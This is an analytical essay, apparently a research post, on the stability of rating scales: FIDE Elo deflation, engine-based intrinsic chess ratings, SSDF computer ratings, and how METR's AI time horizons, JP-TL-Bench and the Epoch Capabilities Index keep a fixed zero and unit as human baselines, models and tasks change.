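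The correction would have changed both constants in a conversion from these ratings to another scale. If the constants were $a = -4$ and $c = 120$ before the change, they would become $a = -15.1$ and $c = 72$ for ratings below 2000 and stay the same above it. A single straight line would no longer work for the whole list.

FIDE also changed how it calculates starting ratings, adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer scores one point from five games against players rated 1500. Based on those games alone, the starting rating would be about 1260. With the two draws, the newcomer has two points from seven games against opponents averaging 1586, which gives a rating of about 1430. FIDE raised the rating floor to 1400 as well, because in Sonas's simulations deflation quickly returned if the lower ranges were kept.

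Under the 400-point rule, FIDE treats any rating lead above 400 points as exactly 400, which limits the favourite's expected score to 92%. In 2022 FIDE restricted the rule to one game per tournament. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, reports that about 24,000 players lost points as a result and calls for FIDE to return the points. FIDE later restored the rule in full, which let strong players gain 0.8 points from each win over a much weaker player. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 such wins, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* recounts, and within weeks FIDE had ended the rule for players rated 2650 or more.

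Sonas's simulation of the two previous years led him to expect that the 2024 correction would remove about two-thirds of the gap between predicted and actual scores. There is little evidence of what happened next. The blogger vladchess (2024), in *FIDE rating changes*, found that a group of players classed as stable lost three points on average in the first seven months. Vladchess's later post, *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, reports that ratings have fallen at every percentile, including the top 1%. But percentiles also fall when many weak players join, even if nobody's rating changes, so this drop is poor evidence of deflation.

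### Judging players by their moves

The number of highly rated players is also hard to interpret. Between 2010 and 2024 the list had about 20,000 to 21,000 players rated 2200 or more, although the pool as a whole grew rapidly. Sonas takes this as a sign that deflation had reached the top of the list, since some of the many new juniors should have become masters. Regan and colleagues had fitted the earlier growth in masters with a curve that levels off at about 22,250, as an animal population does when food runs short, and predicted little further growth. Their prediction was right, but Sonas's explanation also implies a levelling-off. To decide between the two explanations, we need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on ratings.

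Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, judged players by the quality of their moves. They had a chess engine, Rybka 3, evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position from more than 6,000 games. The games came from 1976–79, 1991–94 and 2006–09, and both players in each game had ratings close to the same multiple of 100. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight turns, where players often follow memorised openings, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

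They then estimated how likely players at each level were to choose each move. If the engine's best move has probability $p_0$, the probability of move $i$ is

$$p_i = p_0^{\,\exp\left[(\delta_i/s)^{\kappa}\right]}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is how much worse the move is than the best one, in pawns, with differences counting for less when one side is well ahead. Players with a small $s$ notice small differences between moves, and players with a large $\kappa$ rarely make bad mistakes. Suppose there are only two reasonable moves and $\delta$ is 0.5 for the worse one. With the values of $s$ and $\kappa$ fitted to the 2006–09 games, players rated 2600 choose the worse move about 16% of the time and players rated 1600 about 25%.

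In the follow-up study, Regan and colleagues turned these numbers into an intrinsic rating. They calculated the average error per move, $e$, that players with a given $s$ and $\kappa$ would make on a common set of positions, and fitted a line to the 2006–09 ratings:

$$\text{intrinsic rating} = 3571 - 15{,}413\,e$$

An error of 0.0689 gives 2509, for example. These are the intrinsic ratings of players from each period:

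| Official rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2600 | 2609 | 2609 | 2589 |
| 2500 | 2547 | 2537 | 2528 |
| 2400 | 2406 | 2406 | 2435 |
| 2300 | 2257 | 2248 | 2304 |

If ratings had inflated, players with a given rating would have played better in the 1970s than in the 2000s. At 2500 and 2600 they did, by about 20 points, but at 2300 and 2400 they played worse. Averaged over the four levels, ratings deflated by only 9 points in 30 years. Regan and Haworth concluded there had been "little or no" inflation.

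Many chess players believe that ratings have inflated, partly because high ratings are now common. Anatoly Karpov led the list in 1981 with 2695, and 45 players had 2700 or more when Regan and colleagues wrote. Ratings have clearly inflated if 2700 should indicate a contender for the world championship, but not if it should indicate a certain quality of play, because today's 2700 players make moves at least as good as Karpov's.

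The size of a rating point may also have changed. In the table, the 300 official points between 2300 and 2600 correspond to 352 intrinsic points in the 1970s, 361 in the 1990s and 285 in the 2000s. Sonas found the same kind of spreading further down the list, though the intrinsic ratings are precise only to the nearest ten points or so, and part of the difference may be noise. The data end in 2009, before the largest influx of low-rated juniors, so they don't conflict with Sonas's evidence of later deflation.

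An engine is useful for comparing games from different years because the same version with the same settings evaluates a game from 1978 exactly as it evaluates one from 2008. But its evaluations can be wrong. Regan and Haworth estimated the strength of Rybka 3, at the depth they used, to be about 2650 to 2700, no better than the best players in their sample. Results from single events are also very noisy. Karpov's intrinsic rating at the Linares tournament was 2569 in 1993 and 2917 in 1994.

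Intrinsic ratings can also be used to compare pools whose players seldom meet. Regan and colleagues analysed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open, where many players had both a Canadian rating and a FIDE rating. The players' FIDE ratings seemed too low for how well they played, probably because they had few chances to play in FIDE-rated events. In the subset of games against strong opponents, intrinsic ratings averaged 47 points above FIDE ratings, but individual players' intrinsic ratings ranged from about 450 points above their FIDE rating to about 450 below it.

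### Computer ratings and human ratings

Chess programs have had their own rating lists since the 1980s. The best known is from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members play programs against each other at home. The association explained in about 1995 that such games give only "a relative rating that is just valid among those computers". SSDF set the level of its list using several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments, so that a program's rating would match what it would earn against Swedish players.

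Even then, the level of ratings depended on the country. In one version of its explanation, SSDF puts American ratings about 150 points above Swedish ones, and in another it puts them 50 points above.

SSDF lowered the whole list several times when programs seemed overrated compared with people. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists six reductions between 1985 and 1989, ranging from 3 to 70 points and totaling about 180. In 2000 SSDF subtracted another 100 points because the top programs' ratings still seemed too high.

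Lowering every rating by the same amount corrects the zero point but not the unit. In *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* (2000), written shortly before that year's change, Tomic argued that the top programs were overrated compared with people and the bottom ones underrated. Tomic reasoned that the programs all had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, which exaggerated the differences between them. This was an argument in a forum, not a measurement. If Tomic was right, subtracting 100 points made the ratings at the top more accurate and those at the bottom less accurate. Faster hardware would also have helped less against people than SSDF's figures suggest. In games between programs, doubling the clock speed was worth about 70 points.

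Checking any of this required more games against people, which SSDF already found hard to arrange in the mid-1990s because the programs had become so strong. In *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, Haworth, Biswas and Regan later put the best engines 300 to 400 points above the best people, and knew of no prominent match on equal terms since December 2006.

One-sided games are also less informative. Ignoring draws, a rating gap estimated from 100 games has a standard error of about 35 points if the players are equal, about 60 if one is 400 points stronger, and about 175 if one is 800 points stronger, because the weaker player then wins only one game in a hundred. SSDF regarded matches between programs more than 400 points apart as meaningless.

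The SSDF list continued without human players, and by May 2023 it covered 162,991 games by 435 computers (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023). A dedicated chess computer running Komodo 12.1 was rated 3177, which is 373 points above Carlsen's current rating. But the computer and human pools no longer play each other, and their ratings are connected only by a long chain of games between programs, leading back to programs that once played people.

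Linking two rating pools requires ongoing games between them, close enough that both sides win some. Old results go out of date even if the programs never change, because human ratings shift. If games in 2023 had shown that a program played like a person with a FIDE rating of 1500, the equivalent rating a year later would have been 1700.

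## Whether time horizons move when different people are timed

Adding a strong new model to a centred list lowers the other models' Elo ratings but doesn't change their time horizons. Time horizons would change if METR timed different people or combined the same people's times differently. The measured effects range from a change of a quarter to more than a factor of ten, and a few would also change how fast time horizons grow.

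### Who METR timed

METR's baseliners are mostly contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. The attempts that Kwa and colleagues used took 2,529 hours in total. On the longer tasks, people worked in the same software environment as the models while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing it faster than other baseliners.

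The contractors had not seen a task's code or data before they started. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. It adds that experts would probably finish equivalent work faster in their usual jobs.

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the recorded time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead shrinks the ratio between long and short tasks. Suppose it is five minutes on every task. A 10-minute task then contains five minutes of work, and an eight-hour task contains 7 hours 55 minutes. The amounts of work are 6.6 doublings apart, but the recorded times are only 5.6 doublings apart.

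For tasks under a minute, METR timed its own employees instead of contractors. The employees used a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer, because the usual set-up would have added seconds or tens of seconds. Both the people and the timing method therefore change at around one minute, and only the earliest models have time horizons shorter than that.

Thomas Kwa argues in METR's note on the limitations of time horizons that precision matters little for time horizons this short, because the long-run trend is much the same whether GPT-2's is half a second or three seconds. A rough calculation supports this. OpenAI released GPT-2 about 74 months before o3, which has a time horizon of 110 minutes. From these two models alone, the doubling time is 5.4 months if GPT-2's time horizon is half a second and 6.7 months if it is three seconds. A trend fitted to all the models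 would change less.

### Contractors and maintainers

The largest measured difference between two groups comes from an experiment on METR's own software. Kwa and colleagues made six tasks from five real problems in one of METR's code repositories by splitting one problem in two. They recorded how long the staff who maintain the repository took to solve each task, and had contractors attempt four of the six. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A score of 1 means that they could accept the code as it was, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 that it needed small changes first.

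| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. If that factor applied to every task in METR's suite, timing maintainers instead of contractors would shorten a two-hour time horizon to 10 minutes.

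The factor of 12 almost certainly doesn't apply to every task. The contractors lost much of their time because they didn't know the tools and techniques used in the repository, and one asked "what is bootstrapping again?" METR designed the tasks in its main suite to need little background of this kind, so a maintainer's only advantage on them would be general skill. The factor is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if METR hired better engineers, but it is a reason to be careful about reading a time horizon as hours of an experienced employee's work.

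The maintainers' speed advantage over the contractors also depended on the kind of work, even within one repository. When both groups graded models' solutions, contractors took 8 minutes on average and maintainers took 3.5, a ratio of only 2.3.

The contractors' times predict the models' results better, which is one reason to prefer them. Hilton reran METR's code to get a line for o1, which implies an average success rate on these four problems of 36% using the contractors' times and 77% using the maintainers' times. o1's average score was 43%. Problem 11 shows the mismatch most clearly. It required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, and three models failed it in about 30 attempts. Four problems are weak evidence, and the models struggled for a different reason from the contractors. The models were familiar with the tools but had trouble with the wider context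 of the codebase.

### Estimates for engineers who know the code

A second comparison suggests that times for people with more context can change the growth rate as well as the level. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Its annotators estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and sorted the fixes into four time bands. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from these estimates:

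| Model | Time horizon on METR's tasks | On SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the time horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. Whatever the rating gap between those two models, a conversion fitted to the SWE-bench Verified horizons would have a value of $c$ (the rating points per doubling) less than half as large as one fitted to METR's. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

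To find out why, Kwa and colleagues timed their own baseliners on six of the SWE-bench tasks. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours each took between two and three hours. For contractors, the estimates were about right on the long tasks but much too low on the short ones. Knowing the code seems to save a similar amount of time on any fix, which is a much larger share of the total when the fix is quick.

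Six tasks are too few to show how much of the difference this explains, particularly since they differ from METR's tasks. Part of the difference also comes from how METR turned bands into times. It assigned 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15, to every fix in the shortest band. If it had assumed the quickest fixes take five minutes instead of one, the figure would have been 8.7 minutes, and the weaker models' time horizons would have been longer.

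### Averages, failures and estimates

The 25% increase that Kwa's note gives for switching to the arithmetic mean is close to what the lognormal response-time model predicts. Given the spread between attempts that METR measured, the arithmetic mean of four times should be about 26% above the geometric mean. The increase would tend to be slightly smaller for long tasks, because they have fewer successful attempts, and a task with only one success has the same human time under either mean. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' performance better.

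METR's treatment of failed attempts matters more. On the tasks timed by its employees, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks only 286 of 558 did, and METR left out the failed attempts. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after six. METR's human time is the geometric mean of the two successes, 2.8 hours. But the third attempt suggests that the task can take more than six hours. Survival analysis, which can account for unfinished attempts, gives a typical time of about 4.3 hours if times have the usual spread.

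That calculation assumes that the third person would have finished eventually, and that we can infer nothing more about their speed from their decision to stop. This is doubtful because METR's pay scheme rewarded people for dropping tasks that looked slow. Those who gave up may have been the ones who would have taken longest, in which case even 4.3 hours is too short. But as Rein pointed out, some people may have failed because they were bored or didn't know the tools, and those failures are weak evidence of how long a task takes the people METR is trying to time.

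Estimates made up 12% of the human times in the original suite (21 of 169), and Nguyen and Fithian report that they make up 29% in the newer one. METR's researchers based their estimates partly on informal test runs and on similar tasks that people had completed. METR has checked such estimates on tasks that baseliners later completed, and the spread it reports implies that about 70% were within a factor of three of the true time. In a discussion of the data, Barry recalled hearing 60%.

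As Cotra (2026) also notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, long tasks more often have guessed times, but it isn't clear which way this biases the results. The longest recorded times in any noisy collection are more likely to be too long than too short, and METR found that capping every task at eight hours cut recent models' time horizons by 10–15%. Leaving out failures, however, makes the timed tasks look shorter than they are.

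### The baseliners' own time horizon

METR can also fit its curve to people. Kwa and colleagues expected baseliners to have a time horizon of around eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. By that estimate, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes was already longer than that of the people whose times define the scale.

Kwa and colleagues don't accept the comparison. METR wanted times from successful attempts and didn't try to measure how often people succeed. The pay scheme encouraged quitting, and in the recordings some people gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. These are good reasons to think that 1.5 hours is too low, but they don't establish that eight hours is right. Nobody has measured how often the same people would succeed if METR paid them to persist.

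*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the 50% threshold with the human baseliners' success rate, which falls to 22% on 16-hour tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of the longest tasks on which the model is more reliable than the baseliners. GPT-5's time horizon is 2.3 hours at the 50% threshold and 4.5 hours by this measure. Time horizons double every 1.9 months by this measure, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's over the same period.

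The new measure is very sensitive to the human data. If a model's log-odds of success are $\alpha_m - \beta_m \log t$ and the baseliners' are $\alpha_h - \beta_h \log t$, the two curves cross where

$$\log t = \frac{\alpha_m - \alpha_h}{\beta_m - \beta_h}$$

As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point grows without limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the analysis's author warned against reading much into the number and called for better human baselines. If people with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's time horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

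This measure can't have a fixed conversion to ratings. As a model's slope approaches the human slope, its rating rises by a finite amount while its time horizon doubles any number of times. METR's 50% threshold avoids this problem because it depends on people only for the length of each task.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

METR's published intervals account for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the results of each model's attempts, but they treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, also accounts for uncertainty in the human times, which arises because each task has few human attempts, some attempts failed, and some times are estimates. AI wrote nearly all of the reanalysis code, which is public.

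The confidence intervals became 14% wider, a modest change because they were already so wide. For example, METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Widening it by 14% on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 1.5 to 24 hours.

Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, or about 0.36 to 0.56 doublings. Even if the weakest model had gained 28% and the strongest 47%, the gap between their horizons would have grown by only 0.2 doublings, so correcting for failures affects the level of the scale much more than its unit.

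The largest effect, a factor of 2.3, occurs if the baseliners as a group differ in speed from the people METR means to represent by as much as individuals typically differ from each other. Claude Opus 4.5's original estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes would become about 2 hours or about 11 hours, depending on which group is faster. A different recruitment policy could easily produce an error this large, but bad luck is unlikely to, because individual differences average out over a big enough pool.

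The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, which is strong evidence that random errors and a uniform difference in speed have little effect on the growth rate. This doesn't rule out a difference in speed that varies with task length, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test for one.

### Whether stronger baseliners got the harder tasks

METR tries to give baseliners tasks that suit them, which is sensible if the aim is to collect successful attempts. But it may also mean that stronger people time the harder tasks, as in this invented case:

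| | Short task | Long task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 20 min | not attempted |
| Ben | 10 min | 4 h |
| Cara | not attempted | 2 h |
| Human time | 14 min | 2 h 50 min |

The long task takes Ben 24 times as long as the short one, and the ratio would presumably be the same for Ann and Cara. But the recorded human times differ by a factor of only 12, because Ann, who is slow, helped to time the short task, and Cara, who is fast, helped to time the long one. If the best models took two years to progress from the short task to the long one, METR would calculate a doubling time of 6.7 months from the recorded times. Using Ben's times alone, the doubling time would be 5.2 months.

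By Ben's standard, the time horizons are also at the wrong level, too long for the weaker models and too short for the stronger ones. A single correction factor can't fix both errors, and $c$ would be too large.

Only Ben makes the problem visible. Without him, we couldn't tell whether Cara took two hours because she is fast or because the task is short, just as we can't tell which of two groups of Arena models is better if votes only compare models within the same group. With records of who attempted which task, an analyst could estimate each person's speed and each task's length together, provided that enough people had attempted both short and long tasks.

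Even if METR had assigned tasks at random, leaving out failures could produce a similar pattern. Nearly everyone succeeds on short tasks, but on many of the longest fewer than half do, and those who succeed are probably abler than those who don't. In the extreme case where the slower half of attempts at a long task all fail, the remaining times average only about 54% of the typical time. Kwa and colleagues accept that the times for longer tasks may be underestimates for this reason, and that METR may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler's version that counts failures should correct part of this bias, but it can't correct for strong people having received the hard tasks, because the failures it adds come from strong people too.

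### The case for trusting the slope

Kwa concedes most of the points about the level of time horizons, writing in METR's note that Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Kwa thought the growth rate and the date when the trend would reach one month of work mattered most.

A calculation by Kwa and colleagues shows why forecast dates depend so little on the current length of time horizons. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a month of working time (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If every time horizon were half as long, AI would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later. By the same arithmetic, the 12-fold gap between contractors and maintainers would add 2.2 years. At the pace of 2025, when time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months,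 it would add about one year.

METR also repeated its analysis on a slightly earlier version of the data, using the fastest person's time for each task, then the slowest person's, and then only the times of the baseliners whose ability it was most confident in. It found the results largely robust, even though the slowest of three people with the usual spread typically takes between three and four times as long as the fastest.

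This is a good defence of the trend up to 2025, although none of these checks fully rules out a mismatch between strong baseliners and hard tasks. It helps less with converting a rating into a time horizon, because the conversion depends on the horizon's absolute level. A conversion fitted to METR's data can only give the hours of work for contractors new to the code. A result of three hours might correspond to 15 minutes for the people who maintain that code.

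## Ways to hold the zero still when models and tasks are replaced

Even if METR always timed the same kind of contractor, it would have to keep replacing its tasks, because models now complete most of the old ones. Rating lists also lose old models when companies withdraw them. Exam boards write new questions for new pupils every year, and they use a standard method called test linking to keep scores on one scale.

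### Linking two tests

Suppose pupils average 60% on one year's mathematics exam and 66% on the next year's. The second group may be better, or the second exam may be easier, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. To find out, the board needs something common to both exams, either repeated questions or a group of pupils who sit both.

Suppose the board fits a Rasch model to each exam separately, setting the average pupil's ability to zero each time. The repeated questions have an average difficulty of 0.4 on the first scale and 0.1 on the second. Adding 0.3 to every number on the second scale makes the two averages match. The second year's pupils then average 0.3, so they were better than the first year's.

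The repeated questions never all give exactly the same gap. If the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.4, then 16 repeated questions give the link a standard error of 0.1, which is 17 points on the Elo scale. Over ten yearly links, independent errors of this size build up to about 55 points.

Errors in the same direction build up faster. Suppose each year a few more pupils have seen the repeated questions in advance, so the questions look 0.1 easier than they are. The board then overestimates the pupils' improvement by 0.1 each year, and after ten years the scale has inflated by 174 points.

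AI researchers can link old and new versions of a scale through shared tasks or shared models, but tasks leak onto the internet or become too easy, and old models become unavailable. The shared tasks or models also have to cover a wide range of ability for researchers to detect a stretch in the scale as well as a shift.

### Twenty frozen opponents

One way to avoid links is to keep the same opponents. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does this for translation between Japanese and English. A new model translates 70 passages, which range from a simple conversation to the opening of a notoriously difficult detective novel. An AI judge then compares each translation with those of 20 anchor models, for a total of 1,400 comparisons. Testing a model costs about $7.

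Lin and Lensenmayer picked the 20 anchors by hand from nearly 200 models, so that their win rates were spaced roughly evenly from 2% to 96%. They then saved the anchors' translations and the judge's verdicts on them. To score a new model, they add its 1,400 results to the saved verdicts and run a Bradley–Terry fit on only the anchors and that model. Because no other new model is in the fit, adding or removing one can't change any other model's score, whereas it can with Arena's anchor.

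The published score runs from 0 to 10:

$$\text{score} = 10\,\sigma(\theta - \bar\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the natural logarithm of the model's strength and $\bar\theta$ is the average over the 21 models. Because this average includes the newcomer, a newcomer $d$ above the anchors' average is only $20d/21$ above $\bar\theta$. This shrinks all newcomers' distances by the same 5%, so it does no harm to comparisons between them.

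Lin and Lensenmayer limit their claim of stable scores to cases where the anchor set, the judge, its prompt and settings, and the fitting code all stay the same. The judge is the hardest to preserve because Google decides how long the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, remains available. The judge is also one of the anchors, so it might favour its own translations or those of related models, although bilingual reviewers who checked a subset also preferred the Gemini models.

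Replacing the judge would mean judging everything again, but the translations are on file, so the anchor models would not need to run again. The anchor set involved 14,002 judgments, which cost about half a cent each, so a new judge could repeat them for roughly $66 at the same price. The scores from the two judges would still need a link, which the anchors' saved translations could provide.

A more serious limit is that models improve while the anchors stay the same. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, both newer than the anchors, won 97.3% and 97.5% of their comparisons when translating into Japanese, and each scored 9.99 out of 10. There are 680 comparisons in that direction, so Flash lost about 18 and Pro about 17, and that difference of one loss is nearly all the evidence on which model is better.

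The 0-to-10 scale makes this look worse than it is. Near 5, a change of 0.01 in the score corresponds to less than one Elo point, but a score that rounds to 9.99 covers a range about 190 Elo points wide. Publishing $\theta$ instead would remove the rounding problem but wouldn't add information. Almost all of a strong newcomer's losses come against the best few anchors, and it meets each of them only 70 times. If it beats the best anchor 90% of the time, the estimate of its lead over that anchor has a standard error of about 70 Elo points. A model that won every comparison would have infinite estimated strength.

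Stronger anchors would help, but adding them changes the benchmark. In Lin and Lensenmayer's versioning scheme, an update from 1.0 to 1.0.1 may correct errors without affecting comparability. Version 1.1 could change some anchors while keeping a rough calibration, and scores from version 2.0 would not be directly comparable with earlier ones. The frozen set therefore postpones the need for a link until the anchors become too weak.

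### Two models with assigned scores

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* takes the opposite approach and lets nearly everything change. It combines many benchmarks, so it can drop an old one and add a harder one. Models that have attempted both benchmarks link them, much as an exam board links two exams through people who took both.

The index gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

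$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for ratings. So is the size of the unit, because doubling every $C$ and $D$ while halving every $\alpha$ changes no prediction. Fixing both requires assigning two values, as the Lexile Framework does with two sets of books.

When the index launched in 2025, those values were 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so one point was a twentieth of the gap between the two models. GPT-5 had scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Its score rose to 150 only because the scale changed, and any conversion fitted to the old numbers would have needed a new $a$ and $c$.

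Fixing two scores doesn't stop the others from moving. Suppose that new benchmark results raise the estimated capability of GPT-5, and of no other model, by a tenth of its distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5 has to stay at 150, so the correction appears everywhere else:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A weaker model | 110 | 112 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 150 |
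| A stronger model | 174 | 170 |

The strongest model loses four points because it is the furthest from the anchors. The best models now score well above GPT-5. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the original anchors still apply, that model is further from GPT-5 than the anchors are from each other.

The choice of benchmarks can also change the order of the models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When the index used only software engineering benchmarks, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Adding several more software benchmarks could therefore put Fable 5.1 ahead overall, even if neither model changed. The software version of the index is probably the better choice for a conversion into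 time horizons, because METR measures those mostly on software tasks.

The fitting method matters too. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, switched the index to a fit that estimates uncertainty better and allows direct comparisons between models. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, soon pointed out a weakness at the top of the scale. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so an analyst working with log-odds has to replace it with a lower score. A score of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, and 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9. The strongest models get most of the perfect scores, so this choice stretches the top of the scale and barely changes the rest.

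The index can continue indefinitely as long as somebody keeps testing models on overlapping sets of benchmarks. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score close to zero on many of the hardest new benchmarks, and the newest models get nearly full marks on the old ones. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newest models therefore requires a chain of intermediate models and benchmarks, and errors accumulate along the chain, as they do for an exam board.

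### METR's first replacement of its tasks

In principle, METR's scale needs no common models or tasks to link one suite to another, because METR labels every task in minutes of human time. Two suites with no tasks in common should give a model the same time horizon if METR timed similar people for both and tasks of a given length are equally hard for AI in both. METR's release of Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 makes it possible to check this.

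The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could cheat. Of the changed tasks, 26 got a new human time. The two suites share 102 unchanged tasks, less than half of the new suite.

METR ran 14 models on the new suite, out of the 33 it had measured on the old one. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could not use the new software without major changes. METR had managed to run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them. These are some of the time horizons on both suites:

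| Model | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Older models' time horizons fell on the second suite and newer models' rose, so the scale stretched. METR lists seven models with results on both suites. The best-fit line for the logarithms of their time horizons, second suite against first, has a slope of 1.26. A conversion that used 120 rating points per doubling on the first suite would therefore need about 95 on the second.

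Nearly all of this stretch lies between the two versions of GPT-4 and the five models from 2025. Among those five, the slope is 1.03, and time horizons rose by an average of 23%. A conversion fitted only to the 2025 models would therefore have needed only a new $a$, while one that also included GPT-4 would have needed a new $c$ as well. But five models is a small sample, and each time horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two.

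GPT-4's time horizons may have moved so much because they are in the range Nguyen and Fithian found to be nearly flat, where a small change in how many tasks a model completes can correspond to a large change in its time horizon.

The doubling time moved as well:

| Models released | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
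| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it appears. METR had no results for the three earliest models on the new suite, so it reused their old time horizons and drew one trend through both sets of numbers. If GPT-3.5's time horizon would have been shorter on the new tasks, as GPT-4's was, the reused value is too long and the combined trend rises too slowly.

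METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. That seems the best explanation, because the scale stretched even though only 26 of the old tasks got new human times and the unit was minutes throughout. Human time determines each task's label, but a suite's time horizons also depend on how hard tasks with that label are for models. In a later analysis, METR called the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

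At the same time, METR switched the software that runs the tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of this switch, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Some of this is noise between runs, though GPT-4o and o3 completed significantly more tasks in Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same time horizons in both systems, so METR was probably right that the software explains little of the overall change.

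Changing how time horizons are calculated can also move the scale. When METR removed the penalty that had made its curves too shallow, recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less, so the distances between models changed too.

Another risk is that tasks leak into a model's training data. About 15% of the tasks in suite 1.1 are public. When METR left them out, the time horizon changed by only 5–10% for most models, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks, so several hours of the time horizon depended on them, whether or not the model had trained on them. On one of these tasks, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. A real improvement is more likely than a leak, because Anthropic told METR that it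 had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks of this type.

### Tasks too long to time

The expansion was mainly meant to measure stronger models. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its time horizon. But the number of those long tasks that METR had timed people on fell from six to five, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

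Such estimates, which METR takes from experts or test runs, are individually rough. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average over 26 tasks would typically be off by about 23%. A tendency to overestimate or underestimate long projects would not cancel. If every estimate above eight hours were twice the true time, adding more tasks estimated the same way would not correct the top of the scale.

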